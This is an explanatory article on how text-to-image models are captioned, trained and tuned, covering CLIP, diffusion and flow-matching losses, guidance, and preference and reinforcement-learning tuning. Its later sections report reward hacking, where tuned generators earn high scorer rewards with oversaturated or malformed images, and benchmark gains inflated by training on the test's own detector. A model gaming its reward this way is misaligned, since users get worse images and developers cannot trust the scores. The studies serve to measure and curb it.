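### Mistakes that pass to the generator

Captioning models also describe things that aren't there. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, used two of them to caption 400,000 web images, then used GPT-4o to check the objects named in 1,000 captions from each. It classified 17% of the objects from one model and 20% from the other as absent from the picture. The rate for the original web captions was similar, at 19%, but they named only about two objects each. The new captions named six or seven,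 so they contained about one nonexistent object on average. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so these figures are approximate, and current captioning models may be more accurate.

Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, tested whether accuracy or detail matters more. They took about 8,000 images with careful human captions and used a language model to introduce errors into some sentences. They also varied the amount of detail by adding up to three descriptions of particular regions. After further training of an existing generator on each version, they measured how well it followed prompts about colour, shape, texture, position and interactions between objects:

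| Training captions | Average score | Position score |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in every sentence, no added detail | 0.238 | 0.088 |
| Errors in every sentence, three added descriptions | 0.300 | 0.173 |
| Accurate, no added detail | 0.320 | 0.151 |
| Accurate, three added descriptions | 0.347 | 0.199 |

On average, short accurate captions worked better than long ones with errors, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than length. The exception was position, where the longer captions did better, perhaps because the short ones mentioned it so rarely that even flawed examples helped.

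DALL-E 3's pictures reflect the strengths and weaknesses of its captioner. OpenAI made sure the captioner recorded prominent words in images, and DALL-E 3 could write text when asked, though it sometimes dropped or added letters. The captioner was unreliable about where objects stood, and DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "underneath". The captioner also invented or omitted species names for plants and birds, and DALL-E 3 was unreliable at drawing particular species. A user who asked for *Arum dioscoridis*, a Mediterranean plant, could get the wrong flower even if the training data contained many good photographs of the right one. Describing the flower's shape and colour in the prompt can help, but only if the user knows what it looks like.

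### Counts, left and right, and absence

Better captions could solve the problem of specifying an image only if captioning models described the difficult details correctly and often enough. Kamath and colleagues examined the training text of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model. GPT-4 had written much of this text, with instructions to include object counts and relative positions. Counting words appeared in 12.4% of the text, but only an estimated 6.0% correctly counted something visible. Many of the false keyword matches were wrong numbers, or "left of" where the picture showed "right of".

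They also gave vision-language models from 2024 and earlier a set of multiple-choice and counting questions. The best models chose the right spatial relation between two household objects about 98% of the time and counted up to ten objects correctly about 92% of the time. Models did much worse at recognising what was absent. When asked which of four statements of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]" was true, GPT-4o was right 22% of the time, slightly below chance, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, was right 65% of the time. The captioning models that developers use now are newer and probably better, but recognising a true statement among four is easier than including it in a caption unprompted.

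Generators have become much better since DALL-E 3 at positioning objects as described in the prompt. Li and colleagues list a GenEval position score of 0.43 for DALL-E 3 and 0.88 for their own model, which they trained mostly on machine-written captions. Better captioners may explain part of this gain, but the two models also differ in design and in the rest of their training.

Longer captions are less likely to lead to more mentions of what is absent from an image. When Kamath and colleagues required people to write more, without saying what to include, people added more of what they already tended to mention. Specific instructions worked much better. When annotators captioned the same 100 photographs, 2% of captions said that something was absent under COCO's original instructions, compared with 52% under instructions that explicitly asked for it. Recaptioning prompts are often far more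 general. Zeng and colleagues asked their captioning model only to "describe the image in detail using one paragraph", without asking it to mention anything absent, such as a missing spoon.

A developer could instruct the captioning model to mention missing objects. Almost everything is missing from any picture, so the useful ones to mention are those a viewer would expect to see, such as a spoon beside a teacup. The model would therefore have to identify what is normal in each scene. Kamath and colleagues lacked the resources to build a full training set with their instructions, and they studied models that interpret pictures, so it is still unknown whether such captions would train a generator to follow "no spoon".

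## Training the model to connect words with pictures

Once the pictures have captions, developers usually train the text encoder and the generator separately. For each one they choose an objective, a formula that scores the network's output on a training example. The score is normally a loss, which training reduces by adjusting the network's parameters. A model can learn anything that helps lower the loss, but it learns other things only by accident.

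### Matching captions to pictures

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes training both on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, the researchers searched for pairs whose text included one of 500,000 words and phrases, and took at most 20,000 pairs for each.

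Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to predict each picture's caption word by word, but it learned slowly. A simpler network that predicted only which words the caption contained, in no particular order, learned to recognise the subjects in ImageNet three times as fast. They then switched to an easier task, called contrastive training, in which the network picks out which caption in a batch belongs to which picture. This made learning another four times as efficient.

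For a batch of N pairs, the software computes the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ between every picture i and every caption j. The loss for picture i is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. The temperature τ controls how strongly that probability responds to differences in similarity.

In a batch of three pairs, the first picture shows the cups and the teapot. Its similarity is 0.3 to its own caption, 0.2 to a caption about a cat and 0.1 to one about a sailing boat. Dividing these by a temperature of 0.1 gives 3, 2 and 1, whose exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7. The probability of the right caption is 20.1 / 30.2, or 0.665, and the loss is −log 0.665, or 0.41. If training raises the first similarity to 0.5 without changing the others, the probability rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07. The full objective also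 calculates the loss for choosing the right picture for each caption, and averages the two losses.

CLIP's actual batches had 32,768 pairs, so the model compared each picture with 32,767 wrong captions as well as the right one. Training also adjusted the temperature, which started at 0.07 and could not fall below 0.01. At 0.01, the original three similarities would give the right caption a probability of 0.99995, so small differences in similarity can produce large differences in probability.

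### Why the model can ignore word order

In the batch of three, the word "teapot" is enough to find the right caption. The model would have to match each color to its object only if the batch also contained a caption such as "three blue cups to the left of a red teapot". Such a similar caption rarely appears, even among 32,768 random ones. A text encoder that treats the caption as an unordered bag of words can therefore reach a low loss.

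Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested CLIP's sensitivity to word order with more than 50,000 choices between a correct caption and one with two words or phrases swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose correctly 63% of the time for relations and 62% for attributes, where guessing would give 50%. The weakness isn't inevitable, since BLIP, which also uses a contrastive loss alongside other objectives, got 88% on attributes.

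The researchers also shuffled all the words in the captions of a standard test set of 5,000 pictures, so that a caption like "the grass is eating the horse" might become "eating the grass horse is the". CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of the pictures when the captions were intact and for 34.1% when they were shuffled. Most of CLIP's success on this test therefore didn't depend on word order, though the drop of a third shows that order had some effect.

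If the problem comes from a lack of similar wrong answers in training, adding some should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further, adding captions with swapped words as wrong answers and putting similar pictures in the same batch. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on attributes, with little loss on ordinary tasks.

CLIP may still hold some information about which attributes belong to which objects. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, researchers trained simple classifiers to read an object's colour from CLIP's embedding of a scene with two objects. For computer-drawn shapes, the classifiers were right 96% of the time with image embeddings and 100% with text embeddings, compared with 12% for guessing. But when CLIP had to match the same kind of image to one of two captions with the colours swapped, it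 was right only 56% of the time. The embeddings record which colour goes with which object, but CLIP makes little use of this information when it compares image and text embeddings.

A control experiment makes the text result less impressive. The researchers trained another text encoder to encode colours without linking them to objects, and the classifiers still scored 85% on its embeddings. Even so, a generator that receives CLIP's text embeddings directly may be able to learn to use information that a CLIP score misses.

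### Choosing a text encoder

The main alternative to CLIP is a language model trained on text alone. To predict the missing word in "the horse is eating the ...", a model has to consider what is eating, so training encourages it to attend to word order. Language models also learn from far more text than any set of image captions contains.

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared two text encoders for Imagen, a Google image model. One was T5-XXL, a large language model, and the other was CLIP's text encoder. They did about equally well on ordinary captions, but on DrawBench's harder prompts, people preferred the T5-XXL images for both realism and match to the prompt. Enlarging the text encoder also improved results more than enlarging the image generator. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that the T5 encoder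 may explain why Imagen handled combinations of objects better than earlier generators.

Later models show that the encoder is only one influence. Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity and Beyond*, ran six open-weight models through GenEval:

| Model | Type | Text encoder | Parameters | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | Diffusion | T5 | 0.6 billion | 0.48 |
| SDXL | Diffusion | CLIP | 3.5 billion | 0.54 |
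| Flux-Dev | Diffusion | CLIP and T5 | 12 billion | 0.65 |
| Flux-Schnell | Diffusion | CLIP and T5 | 12 billion | 0.67 |
| Infinity-2B | Autoregressive | T5 | 2 billion | 0.68 |
| Infinity-8B | Autoregressive | T5 | 8 billion | 0.82 |

PixArt-α uses the T5 encoder and scores lower than SDXL, which uses CLIP. But PixArt-α is also about a sixth of the size and was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show that CLIP is better either.

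Some developers use both kinds. Stable Diffusion 3 combines two versions of CLIP with T5-XXL. In *FullFlow*, Bill, Simsar and colleagues (2026) adapted that model and tried it with T5 alone. The pictures matched their prompts about as well as with all three encoders but looked less realistic. The loss of realism may be partly due to suddenly removing two encoders that the original model had trained with.

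T5-XXL may also be larger than necessary. *Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that image prompts resemble only part of the web text T5 was trained on, and describes training a smaller encoder to have the same effect on the image model.

Developers often freeze the text encoder, keeping its parameters fixed while the generator trains. They can then compute every caption's embeddings once, in advance, and save memory. But the generator cannot recover a distinction that the encoder has lost. If two captions produce the same embeddings, they produce the same distribution of pictures.

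### Compressing pictures into latents

A 512-by-512 image has 262,144 pixels, and most of the information in them is detail that people barely notice. Diffusion models that worked directly on pixels used much of their computing time on that detail. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues note that the strongest of these models often took hundreds of GPU-days to train, and that producing 50,000 images took about five days on one GPU.

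The method that became the basis of Stable Diffusion first trains a separate network to compress pictures. An encoder E turns the picture x into a smaller grid of numbers, z = E(x), called a latent. A decoder D turns the latent back into a picture that should look almost the same. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 by 512 picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid, which has 4,096 positions with a few numbers at each.

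The generator then learns to produce latents, and the decoder converts the finished latent to pixels in a single pass. Developers can train the compression network once and reuse it for several generators. The network also limits what a prompt can achieve. If the latent can't represent very small lettering, for example, a more precise prompt won't produce it.

### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model learns from pictures that a program has deliberately damaged. The program takes the latent of a real picture, z₀, and a grid of random noise of the same size, ε, and mixes them. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, describe the simple mixture used in Stable Diffusion 3:

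zₜ = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε

The mixture is the clean latent when t is 0 and pure noise when t is 1. Suppose one number in the latent is 0.8, the noise at that place is −0.4, and t is 0.6. The mixture is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.4), or 0.08.

Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion used a different mixing formula and trained the network to predict the noise. The denoising loss is

L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, c)‖²

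where c is the caption's embeddings and ε_θ is the prediction of a network with parameters θ. The double bars with the small 2 mean that the program squares the error at each place and adds up the results. The average runs over pictures, noise samples and values of t.

Stable Diffusion 3 and many newer models use flow matching instead. The network predicts v, the direction from the clean latent to the noise:

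L = average of ‖(ε − z₀) − v_θ(zₜ, t, c)‖²

In the example, the right answer is −0.4 − 0.8, or −1.2. A prediction of −1.0 would have a squared error of 0.04. (Some papers, including *FullFlow*, run t from noise to picture, which reverses the sign.)

The two losses are closely related. With the straight-line mixture, v = (ε − zₜ) / (1 − t), so a prediction of the noise also gives a prediction of the direction. The choice of loss mainly changes the weight given to errors at different noise levels.

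To generate a picture, the system starts with pure noise at t = 1 and moves towards t = 0 in steps, subtracting a small multiple of the predicted direction each time. With a perfect prediction, one step would be enough: −0.4 − (−1.2) = 0.8. But at the start, many pictures fit both the prompt and the noise. The network minimizes squared error by predicting the average of the possible answers, so a single full step would produce a blurred average of those pictures. Each small step narrows the possibilities, which makes the next prediction more definite.

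Esser and colleagues compared 61 versions of the training objective under 24 combinations of data and settings. Plain flow matching, which uses the straight-line mixture, had an average rank of 5.67, worse than an older noise-prediction method at 2.88. A version that trained more often on intermediate values of t, where the direction is hardest to predict, had the best average rank, 1.54.

### How words reach parts of the picture

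The generator must apply each part of the caption in the right place. Rombach and colleagues used a mechanism called cross-attention. At each position in the latent grid, the network computes a query, a list of numbers that depends on what is forming there. From each token's embedding, it computes a key to compare with the queries and a value containing information to pass on:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

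Q, K and V are the tables of queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. The softmax converts the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each position then receives a weighted average of the values.

Suppose a position where a cup is forming has scores of 2 for "red", 3 for "cups", 0 for "blue" and 1 for "teapot". The weights are 0.24, 0.64, 0.03 and 0.09, so the position receives mostly information about cups and some about redness. A position on the teapot should give more weight to "blue" and "teapot".

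The formula doesn't tie "red" to "cups", though. The cups come out red only if the text encoder has already included redness in the embedding for "cups", or if the generator has learned to weight both words at the same positions. If the generator gives "blue" too much weight there, the cups may turn blue.

Early latent diffusion models used attention inside a U-Net, a network that processes the picture at several scales. Many newer models use a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *DiTailed* (2026) traces this shift in its review of earlier work. *ConceptAttention* (2025) describes Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux as transformers trained with a flow-matching objective.

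In Stable Diffusion 3, text and image embeddings form one long sequence, and every element can attend to every other. The model uses separate parameters for text and images, but information flows both ways, so the representation of a word such as "cups" can change as the picture takes shape. Esser and colleagues found that this worked better than feeding in a fixed text representation. In *Nucleus-Image*, image positions attend to the text, but the text representation doesn't change during generation. This requires less computation because the system computes the text keys and values once and reuses them at every step.

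### One training step

Suppose the photograph of the cups and the teapot is in the training set. Each time it comes up, a latent diffusion model with flow matching goes through these steps:

1. A program selects the photograph and one of its captions, such as "three red cups to the left of a blue teapot, no spoon". About one time in ten, it replaces the caption with an empty one.
2. The text encoder turns the caption into embeddings, and the image encoder compresses the photograph into a latent.
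3. The program picks a value of t, say 0.6, and mixes the latent with random noise.
4. The generator receives the noisy latent, the value of t and the embeddings, and predicts the direction at every position.
5. The program computes the squared error and changes the generator's parameters slightly to reduce it.

In practice, each training step uses many image-caption pairs. Saharia and colleagues used 2,048 pairs per step for 2.5 million steps, or about 5 billion pairs including repeats.

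At high noise levels, the caption provides most of the information about what the picture contains. At low noise levels, the cups are already visible in the noisy latent, so the network can find their edges without using the word "three". Words probably have the most influence early in generation, when the system sets the layout, including how many cups there are and where they stand.

The phrase "no spoon" helps much less. Most captions for pictures of cups and teapots without a spoon don't mention one, so the network already has many examples of tables without spoons. The phrase lowers the loss only as far as the network would otherwise have predicted a spoon. Even then, the effect is small: if a spoon would cover 40 of the 4,096 positions in the latent, getting it wrong affects about 1% of the picture.

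### Guidance

A generator trained this way often follows its prompt only loosely. Most diffusion systems strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) describe in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. This method is the reason for the empty captions in training, which let one network learn to predict both with a caption and without one.

At each step of generation, the system makes both predictions, then moves from the one without the caption, u, towards the one with it, c, and beyond:

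g = u + w (c − u)

The number w is the guidance weight. Suppose that at some position the prediction is 0.20 without the caption and 0.30 with it, a difference of 0.10. A weight of 7.5 multiplies that difference by 7.5, so the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10, or 0.95. A weight of 1 gives 0.30, the ordinary prediction with the caption. Ho and Salimans use a weight of 0 for that ordinary prediction, so 7.5 here is 6.5 in their paper.

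Guidance favours pictures that strongly suggest their caption. A half-hidden cup in dim light is a perfectly good picture of a cup, but a large, well-lit one in the middle of the frame is easier to recognise. As the weight rises, images match their prompts better and look more alike. Ho and Salimans measured this with a model that generated ImageNet subjects from a label:

| Guidance weight (1 = none) | Distance from real photographs (lower is better) | Recognisability score (higher is better) |
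|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.3 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.4 | 158 |
| 2.0 | 7.9 | 298 |
| 5.0 | 21.5 | 421 |

The distance compares a whole set of generated pictures with real ones, so it gets worse if the pictures lack variety. The recognisability score, or Inception score, depends on how confidently a classifier can identify each picture. A little guidance improved both measures. More guidance made pictures easier to recognise but less like the full range of real photographs.

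*Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows the same effect in a simple two-dimensional example. Guidance removed outliers but also crowded the samples into the centre of each group. Ho and Salimans warn that guidance can make rare variations even rarer, which may matter when part of the data is already under-represented.

High guidance weights can also damage the picture. Saharia and colleagues traced the over-bright, unnatural colours in strongly guided images to predictions outside the range of real pixel values, which runs from −1 to 1. Limiting predictions to this range prevented blank images but left colours too strong. Imagen instead rescales the values at each step when too many fall outside the range, which allows higher weights with more natural results.

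The guidance weight lets a user control how strongly the caption affects the image. Raising it should make the cups more reliably red, but different seeds will then produce less varied cups. It can't correct a caption that has the wrong effect, because it amplifies whatever difference the caption makes. If the words "no spoon" make a spoon slightly more likely, a higher weight may make it more likely still.

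### Generating pictures as tokens

Autoregressive models, such as the original DALL-E, treat a picture as a sequence of tokens. An image tokenizer compresses each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, finds the most similar entry in a fixed table called a codebook, and stores that entry's index. A decoder can turn the sequence of indices back into a picture.

The generator learns to predict those numbers the way a language model learns to predict words. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If p is 0.25, the loss is 1.39, and if p is 0.9, it is 0.11.

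A larger codebook preserves more detail but makes learning harder, because each entry appears less often in the training data. In an example from Li and colleagues, a million images are each represented by 256 tokens. Each entry then appears 31,250 times on average in a codebook of 8,192 entries, but only 1,280 times in one of 200,000. The ordinary loss also treats all wrong tokens as equally wrong, even one that would look almost identical to the right one. Li and colleagues, whose codebook has about 132,000 entries, added a loss that gives partial credit for similar tokens.

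Many autoregressive models generate a picture row by row, but the two Infinity models in the GenEval comparison first produce a coarse version of the whole picture and then add finer detail. Infinity-8B came first in every GenEval category, and Shahabadi and colleagues suggest that building each stage on the previous one may help keep the picture consistent. The six models also differ in size and training data, so this is only a possible explanation.

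When a model generates an image row by row, each token depends on the ones before it. By the time the model reaches the third cup, the first two may already be part of its input, which could help it produce the right number, though nothing in the method forces it to count. A standard autoregressive model also can't revise earlier tokens, so if it starts a fourth cup by mistake, it has to continue from there. A diffusion model can still revise the whole picture at each step.

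Li and colleagues built a model that falls between the two. It starts with every token hidden and fills in several at a time, in any position. Most models of this type can't change a token once they have filled it in. But Li and colleagues corrupted some of the visible tokens during training, so their model learned to replace tokens that look wrong.

### One network for text and pictures

Once pictures are tokens, a single network can process them together with words. Li and colleagues started with a language model and replaced its final layer with one that predicts image tokens. The prompt and the picture go through the same transformer, so the system needs no separate text encoder, and prompts can be much longer than the 77 tokens that CLIP accepts. The generator also starts with what the language model has learned about grammar and word order.

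Autoregressive generation doesn't require this design. The Infinity models, for instance, use a separate T5 encoder. A shared network also doesn't have to turn pictures into tokens. Bill and colleagues list several systems that combine word-by-word text generation with diffusion for images. They also adapted Stable Diffusion 3 to write captions as well as generate images, by training additional parameters equal to about 5% of the model. This took less than a day on two graphics cards, which suggests that much of what the model had learned about producing pictures from words also helped it produce words from pictures.

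A shared network can take a conversation, earlier pictures and a new request as a single input, so a user can ask it to "make the second cup green" without describing the whole scene again. But because the parameters are shared, training for one purpose can affect another. When Bill and colleagues added text generation, the changes needed for text were at risk of overwhelming those needed for images, so they had to keep rebalancing the two losses. They also used the original model's predictions as a reference to preserve its ability to generate images.

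### What is known about closed systems

GPT-4o's image generator is the best-known autoregressive system. OpenAI described it as "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o. That description omits how the system turns pictures into tokens, how large its codebook is, how it converts its output to pixels, and how OpenAI balanced text and images in training.

Even less is clear about current systems. ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its successors may have kept the GPT-4o design, but their close connection with a chat model doesn't prove it. Google says it builds its image models on Gemini, but they could still use tokens, diffusion or a combination. Midjourney has disclosed very little about its methods. Li and colleagues describe large latent diffusion models as the leading approach among models with published designs.

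This limits what users can infer from the methods above. A user of a hosted system may not be able to set the guidance weight, and can't tell whether an extra cup in an image came from the text encoder, from guidance or from a token that the model couldn't change after generating it.

### What the objectives leave out

None of these objectives directly measures how many cups a picture contains. The contrastive loss rewards ranking the right caption above the others in the batch, so the word "three" matters only if another caption is otherwise similar. The diffusion loss compares the prediction with one particular photograph, so three perfect cups in slightly different places can produce a large error even though they fit the caption just as well. A token loss makes the same comparison one patch at a time.

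A model can still learn to draw three cups, because pictures captioned "three cups" usually contain three. It learns this as a pattern in the examples and has no separate rule for numbers, so the pattern may not extend to eleven cups, or to three of something that rarely appears in threes. The same applies to "left of" and "no".

This indirect learning can work well. *Nucleus-Image* matched or exceeded leading models on GenEval and two other tests without tuning on human preferences. The model learned from filtered data and detailed captions, using a flow-matching loss and some other technical losses. None of these losses contains rules about objects such as cups or spoons.

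The model learns unwanted content by the same process. Whether a picture shows a watermark, a violent scene or a private person, the model is trained to predict its latent from its caption, and the loss is calculated in the same way. If a picture appears often enough in the training data, reproducing it closely may be an effective way to lower the loss. The resulting changes are spread across parameters that the model also uses for ordinary pictures, so a developer can't simply find and delete the part that draws watermarks.

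## Tuning the model on human preferences and automatic scores

After its main training, a text-to-image model imitates its whole dataset, including dull snapshots and cluttered catalogue photographs. Developers therefore usually tune it with a much shorter round of training that favours good-looking images that match their prompts. Tuning can also teach a model to answer unsafe requests with safe images, as described in a later section.

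### Fine-tuning on chosen images

The simplest method is to train the model a little longer, with the same loss, on a small set of captioned pictures that have the right look. People can pick the pictures, or a program can generate several for each prompt, score them and keep the best.

Training uses only good examples, so the model gets no direct information about what to avoid. It may also copy other features that the chosen pictures share. If most of them have warm evening light, the model may add that light to images whose prompts don't mention it.

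### Learning a score from human comparisons

People usually find it easier to say which of two pictures they prefer than to give each one a consistent mark. Developers therefore show people two images made from the same prompt and record their choice. A reward model then learns to give each image a score r that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the predicted probability that someone prefers A is 0.69. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so it is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if they chose B.

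PickScore and HPSv2, two widely used reward models, are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices, according to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026). They may therefore share CLIP's trouble judging the number and position of objects. A single score also can't show whether people preferred an image for its colours or for having the right number of cups.

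### Preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the generator on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. For a diffusion model, a program adds noise to both images and measures how well the generator removes it. Let e(x) be the squared error of the model in training on image x, and e₀(x) the error of a frozen copy from before tuning. For a preferred image a and a rejected image b, the loss is

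L = −log σ( β × [ (e₀(a) − e(a)) − (e₀(b) − e(b)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The loss falls when the model improves more on the preferred image than on the rejected one. Suppose its error on the preferred image drops from 0.50 to 0.40, while its error on the rejected image rises from 0.50 to 0.52. The difference in brackets is 0.12. With β at 10, the loss is 0.26, compared with 0.69 before tuning.

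The number β controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy before further changes stop lowering the loss noticeably. A smaller β leaves room for larger changes. The loss depends only on the comparison between the two images, so it can fall even when the model gets worse at both, as long as it gets worse faster at the rejected one.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable scores

Software can check some requirements without a human judge. An object detector can count the cups in an image, and text-recognition software can read a sign. In reinforcement learning, the model generates images, a program scores them, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely.

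Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, applied this to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open-weight flow-matching model. Their reward for counting was

r = 1 − |n − m| / m

where m is the number of objects in the prompt and n is the number that the detector found. Four cups instead of three earn 0.67. For lettering, the reward fell with the number of characters that someone would have to change, so "TEA SHP" instead of "TEA SHOP" would earn 0.875.

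The model generated 24 images for each prompt, and the program compared each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a prompt asks for three cups and the model generates four images with 3, 4, 3 and 2 cups, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 1 and 0.67, and the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Training then makes the two correct images more likely and the other two less likely.

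A flow-matching model normally has no randomness after the starting noise, so its individual steps have no useful probabilities to raise or lower. Liu and colleagues added fresh noise at every step and adjusted the predicted direction to keep the distribution of images the same. They also used 10 steps per image during training instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast. The images were visibly rougher, but they only had to be good enough to compare with each other.

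The last part of the design was a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. It grows with the squared difference between the directions that the tuned and original models predict.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| GenEval, attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy of lettering (separately tuned model) | 0.59 | 0.92 |

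GPT-4o scored 0.84 on GenEval in the same comparison. But Liu and colleagues generated their training prompts with GenEval's own scripts and based the reward on its detector. They removed the test prompts from the training set, but training and testing still used the same type of prompt and the same detector. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a later variant at 0.97, which leaves little room for the benchmark to separate methods.

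Liu and colleagues also compared their reinforcement learning method with fine-tuning on the best image in each group and with DPO on the best and worst images. Reinforcement learning scored highest on both GenEval and PickScore. DPO came second when a regularly updated copy of the model generated the images, though very small values of β could make its training collapse.

### Learning from written criticism

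*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses written criticism instead of a numerical score, which doesn't show what needs fixing in an image. If a prompt asks for two red cups and the image has three, a vision-language model points out the mistake and rewrites the prompt to stress that there must be exactly two. A slowly updated copy of the generator receives the rewritten prompt, and the generator learns to match the copy's predictions from the original prompt.

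They tested the method on an open model, Qwen-Image-2512. Besides GenEval, they used GenEval 2, which has harder prompts with more requirements, partly to limit the effect of developers training for the older benchmark. In one variant, the critic also had to approve an image made from the rewritten prompt before the generator could learn from it.

| Critic | GenEval (0–1) | GenEval 2 (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
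| None (original model) | 0.747 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.808 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, with approval of the new image | 0.818 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.882 | 35.5 |

The best gain was 13.5 points out of 100 on GenEval but only about 3 on GenEval 2. A newer generator, Qwen-Image-2.1, improved much more on GenEval 2, from 13.3 to 40.4 on average over three training runs. But it started far below the older model, so some of that gain may have come from correcting unusually poor initial performance.

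Tuning also saves time when people use the model. The original model reached 0.826 on GenEval when it could criticise and redo an image, but this took about 51 seconds per prompt. The tuned model reached 0.818 on the first attempt, in about 4 seconds.

### Images that satisfy the scorer

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in reward scores while people judge the images to be worse. Hong and colleagues studied reward hacking by tuning Janus-Pro, an open-weight autoregressive model, on several rewards. Tuning on HPSv2 produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, while an object detector reward led to simple scenes with the objects in the centre. Every reward led to structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicate limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

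To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one as sound and the other as visibly flawed, and ran the scorers on them:

| Scorer | Sound image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

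HPSv2 performed little better than chance, and the detector usually gave both images the same score. A generator could therefore gain reward for colour or recognisable objects without losing reward for drawing a third arm.

The researchers' own remedy, ArtifactReward, uses a vision-language model to check whether an image has unrealistic faults. A program refined the question given to the model, using about 200 labelled images. When the researchers added ArtifactReward to HPSv2 in tuning the larger Janus-Pro model, the realism score rose from 0.47 to 0.66, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.65 to 0.58. Both scores came from GPT-4o, so human viewers might see a different trade-off.

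Liu and colleagues measured the effect of their KL penalty on the same problem. The tuned model reached 0.95 on GenEval with or without the penalty. A separate image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it, but only to 4.01 with it. Rewarding legible text alone caused similar damage, and *GARDO* (2025) describes the resulting images as noisy, with blurred backgrounds. Stopping training early can also prevent a collapse, but it gives up some of the reward. Training with the penalty took longer and reached nearly the same reward.

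### Fewer styles and faces

If one kind of picture scores slightly higher than the others, a generator can earn the most reward by producing it every time. When Liu and colleagues tuned their model on PickScore without the KL penalty, its pictures converged on one style, and different seeds gave nearly identical results. The aesthetic score still rose from 5.39 to 6.15 and the image-quality score from 4.07 to 4.16. Both scores rate one picture at a time, so they don't measure variety. Liu and colleagues showed the loss of variety in sample pictures but didn't measure it directly.

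When tuning reduces the variety of a model's images, users lose an easy way to get alternatives, because changing the seed no longer changes much. With the penalty, the model kept its variety and its PickScore was almost as high, at 23.31 compared with 23.41 without it.

*DiverseGRPO* (2025) describes the same narrowing in images of people, where nearly identical characters appear from similar viewpoints. The method sorts the images for each prompt into groups of similar ones and adjusts the reward by group size to encourage new kinds of picture. If 20 of 24 portraits have much the same face, the other four can receive a bonus. A KL penalty can't encourage novelty in this way, because it also discourages good pictures that the original model rarely made.

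### Gains that don't carry over

Liu and colleagues tested whether their model had learned to count or had only learned the training prompts. After training on 60 kinds of object, it scored 0.90 on prompts with 20 other kinds, up from 0.64 before tuning. The tuning generalized less well to new numbers of objects. A model trained to draw two, three or four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13% before tuning.

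Tuning on HPSv2 had mixed effects on new prompts. Hong and colleagues tested the tuned models on WISE, a benchmark that requires general knowledge, such as which food belongs to the Mid-Autumn Festival. The smaller Janus-Pro model improved in every respect. The larger one produced more attractive pictures, but its realism score fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and its score for matching the prompt fell from 0.43 to 0.42. Wu and colleagues found a milder decline with their own method, which lost 1 to 4 points out of 100 on prompts that the original model handled well.

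A good GenEval score is also a poor guide to how a model handles harder prompts. *FiRe* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) lists Janus-Pro at 0.80 on GenEval but only 0.25 on GenEval++, a more difficult benchmark. T2I-R1, a version of Janus-Pro tuned with reinforcement learning, scored 0.79 on GenEval and 0.31 on GenEval++.

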